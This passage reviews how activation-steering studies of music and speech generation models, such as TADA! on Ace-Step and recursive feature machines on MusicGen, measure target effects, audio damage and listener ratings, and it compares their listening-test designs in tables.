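A piece of music rarely has one correct version, so researchers often measure how much of the original remains after steering. In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) steered Ace-Step, a model that generates songs from written descriptions. They changed nine properties of the songs, including tempo, mood, and whether there was a piano or a female singer.

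For each property, 100 tracks were generated at 15 positive and 15 negative steering strengths. An alignment score measured how well each track matched a description such as "a piano song", and a second score, LPAPS, estimated how different the track sounded from its unsteered version. Plotting alignment against LPAPS gives a curve for each steering method, and the area under the curve summarises how much of the target effect the method achieves for a given amount of change. If two methods change a track equally, but one adds a clear piano and the other only a faint one, the first has the larger area.

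The curves are comparable only if the methods cover the same range of change, so Staniszewski and colleagues set each method's maximum strength to make the steered track differ from the unsteered one about as much as a track from a different prompt would. They therefore did not look for the strength at which the music breaks down, and they expect quality to fall more noticeably well beyond the tested range.

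Steering worked best when the researchers restricted it to two of the model's 24 cross-attention layers, which bring the text description into the music. With a difference-of-means vector, the area was 0.104 (±0.019) for these two layers and 0.075 (±0.016) for all layers. These margins leave the size of the gain uncertain, but the pattern was the same in two other music models. When the researchers steered every layer except the important ones, the music changed but gained little or none of the target property.

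A change in the music isn't necessarily damage. The paper notes, for example, that a new tempo inevitably alters a song's structure. Like a listening test that uses the unsteered version as its reference, LPAPS counts an added piano as a difference even when the steering was meant to add it. The researchers addressed this in part by repeating the analysis with separate measures of harmony, rhythm, melody and structure. They left tempo out of the rhythm comparison because faster music can't keep its beats in the same places.

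They also used an automatic score for production quality. It averaged 7.40 out of 10 without steering and changed by no more than 0.16 at full strength. Steering two layers with the difference-of-means vector raised it by 0.10, and steering all layers lowered it by 0.05. They excluded mood from this comparison because making the music happier directly biased the score, so automatic scores can apparently also show a halo effect.

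Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, give an example of how such scores can conflict. They steered the model MusicGen towards properties such as a particular note or chord, and supplemented automatic scores with subjective ones. The table shows the automatic results for notes. The two distances measure how much the clips as a group differ from a reference collection, so lower is better. Higher is better for the match with the written prompt.

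| Method | Clips with the right note | Fréchet distance | Maximum mean discrepancy | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the note in the prompt | 44% | 0.107 | 0.414 | 0.342 |
| Steering, strength 0.30 | 46% | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.311 |
| Steering, strength 0.60 | 82% | 0.180 | 0.476 | 0.303 |

The first two methods have almost the same effect, so their other scores can be compared almost directly. Steering looks much better on one distance measure, but slightly worse on the other and on how well the clips match the prompt. None of these scores measures which clips a listener would prefer.

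The damage from steering also varied with the property. Raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.60 increased how often the model produced the right note from 23% to 82%. For time signatures, such as three or four beats to a bar, the same increase raised accuracy only from 17% to 25%, while the second distance grew from 0.36 to 2.65. A developer who tested only notes would therefore judge the method too favourably. Zhao and colleagues also found that steering all 48 layers uniformly noticeably reduced audio quality, so they gave more weight to the layers that best recognised the property.

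### What the music listeners heard

Staniszewski and colleagues also ran a listening test with 32 people and 15 trials, covering three of the nine properties: piano, female vocals and tempo. Listeners rated seven steering methods, both in their ordinary form and restricted to the two important layers. They gave 1,279 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how seamless the edit was, the audio quality, and how gradually the music changed as the strength increased.

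The restricted difference-of-means vector scored highest for a seamless edit, at 3.32, followed by two other restricted activation methods at 3.24 and 3.22. These scores are too close to rank the three methods. Even if all 1,279 ratings were for this question, each version would have received only about 90, and with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of each average would be about 0.1. If the total covers all three questions, the averages are even less certain.

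Restricting the steering has a clearer effect. For the difference-of-means vector, listeners rated the restricted version more seamless in 47% of the comparisons and the ordinary version in 15%, and the rest were ties. In audio quality, the restricted version of every method was preferred or tied, but the differences between methods were smaller.

The question about seamlessness asks listeners to judge in one score whether steering added the property and whether it damaged the original audio. A listener might give a 2 because the piano is missing or because it ruined the singing, so a higher score for the restricted version could reflect a clearer piano, less damage, or both. The separate question about audio quality is a better guide to damage, and the restricted version had a smaller advantage on that question.

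According to the paper, restricted steering "avoids collateral acoustic damage". The listening test supports a weaker conclusion, that restricting a difference-of-means vector to the right layers gives a better overall edit than applying it everywhere. Showing that steering avoided damage would also require quality ratings for the unsteered tracks, and the main text doesn't list these among the versions listeners rated. It also gives only one quality score for each version, averaged across steering strengths, which could hide a decline at the strongest settings.

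The three properties are also fairly easy to test, since most people can tell whether a piano sounds out of place. Steering towards distorted electric guitar or a darker mood would be a harder test, since a rough sound may be part of the style.

### The designs side by side

Neither Xie and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report whether the raters knew which clips came from the steered model, and the main text of the music study doesn't either. None of them describes a listening test of a random vector, although *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* shows that a similar control is feasible. The table row for Wang and colleagues refers to their main test.

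| Study | Listeners | Reference or anchors | Random-vector control | Agreement between raters | Quality at several strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, emotional speech | Number not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No, listeners compared strengths only for emotion |
| Zhou and colleagues, emotional speech | 10 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but gives 95% intervals for the ratings | No, listeners compared strengths only for emotion |
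| Wang and colleagues, mixed emotions | 10 to 13 | None among the nine settings | None among the nine settings | No margins of error in the results table | Yes, at 3 and 5 as well as without steering |
| Vigneaux and Cole, questions and statements | None | The models' own questions and statements, for acoustic measures | Vectors from shuffled labels, compared only by their angle | Does not apply | Yes, but only with acoustic measures and predicted naturalness |
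| Staniszewski and colleagues, music | 32 | Not stated in the main text | Not stated in the main text | Not stated in the main text | No separate scores in the main text |
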